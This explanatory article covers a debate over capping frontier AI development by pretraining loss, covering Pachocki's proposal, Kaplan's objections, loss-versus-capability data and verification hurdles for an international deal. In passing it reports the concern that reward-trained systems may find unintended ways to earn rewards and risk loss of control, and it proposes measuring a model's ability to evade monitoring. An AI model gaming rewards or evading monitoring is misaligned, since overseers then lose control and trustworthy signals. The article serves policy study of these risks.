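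OpenAI measures its models' loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing major results in mathematics. OpenAI expects more transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Pachocki proposes that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and pass each limit only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough. OpenAI's leaders then called for agreed limits on how far AI may surpass people, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

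Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomes the data, publishes Anthropic's own loss curve and calls loss an excellent research tool. But he thinks basing a limit on loss has three drawbacks, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarizes.

The most obvious limitation is that loss measures only *pretraining*, when a model learns to predict text, and not what the model gains from *reinforcement learning*, a later stage that rewards successful answers. Kaplan compares loss with Anthropic's internal index of capability.

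| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was the best of the four models at predicting text, but o1 and o3 were more capable. A limit based only on loss, which measures error in predicting text, would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o1 or o3.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers can change their scores by adjusting the training data or the format of the test. His third is that a cap on loss would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path" (quoted in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point*, 2026). A system trained to earn rewards may find unintended ways to get them, so the cap could make loss of control more likely even as measured progress slowed.

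Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, finds that capability among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity rose about half as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. A cap on perplexity would not prevent this progress. If the same were true of the leading closed models, which Ivanov is unsure about, the cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Developers might also put more effort into reinforcement learning once pretraining was capped, which would make the slowdown smaller.

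These are good reasons not to use perplexity alone, but Pachocki proposed using it with other measurements. Mowshowitz sees the same gaps and still wants every developer to publish its scores. A researcher at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, considers perplexity a much better guide than computing power, because much of the recent acceleration seems to have come from using computing power more efficiently. Kaplan wants to combine measures of general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is accelerating AI research. The last measure is closest to what a ban on recursion would need, but it is much harder to define than loss.

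Each company currently measures loss on its own private code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the curves but not the scores. That might be enough for American companies with outside evaluators in their offices, an arrangement Kaplan favors. A deal between the United States and China would require both countries to use the same test, on text that neither had seen, and to adjust for the different ways their models split text. To keep either government from learning exactly how close the race was, an inspector could report only whether a model was within the limit. But the inspector would also need to know that the developer had submitted its most capable model, and there is currently no way to verify that.
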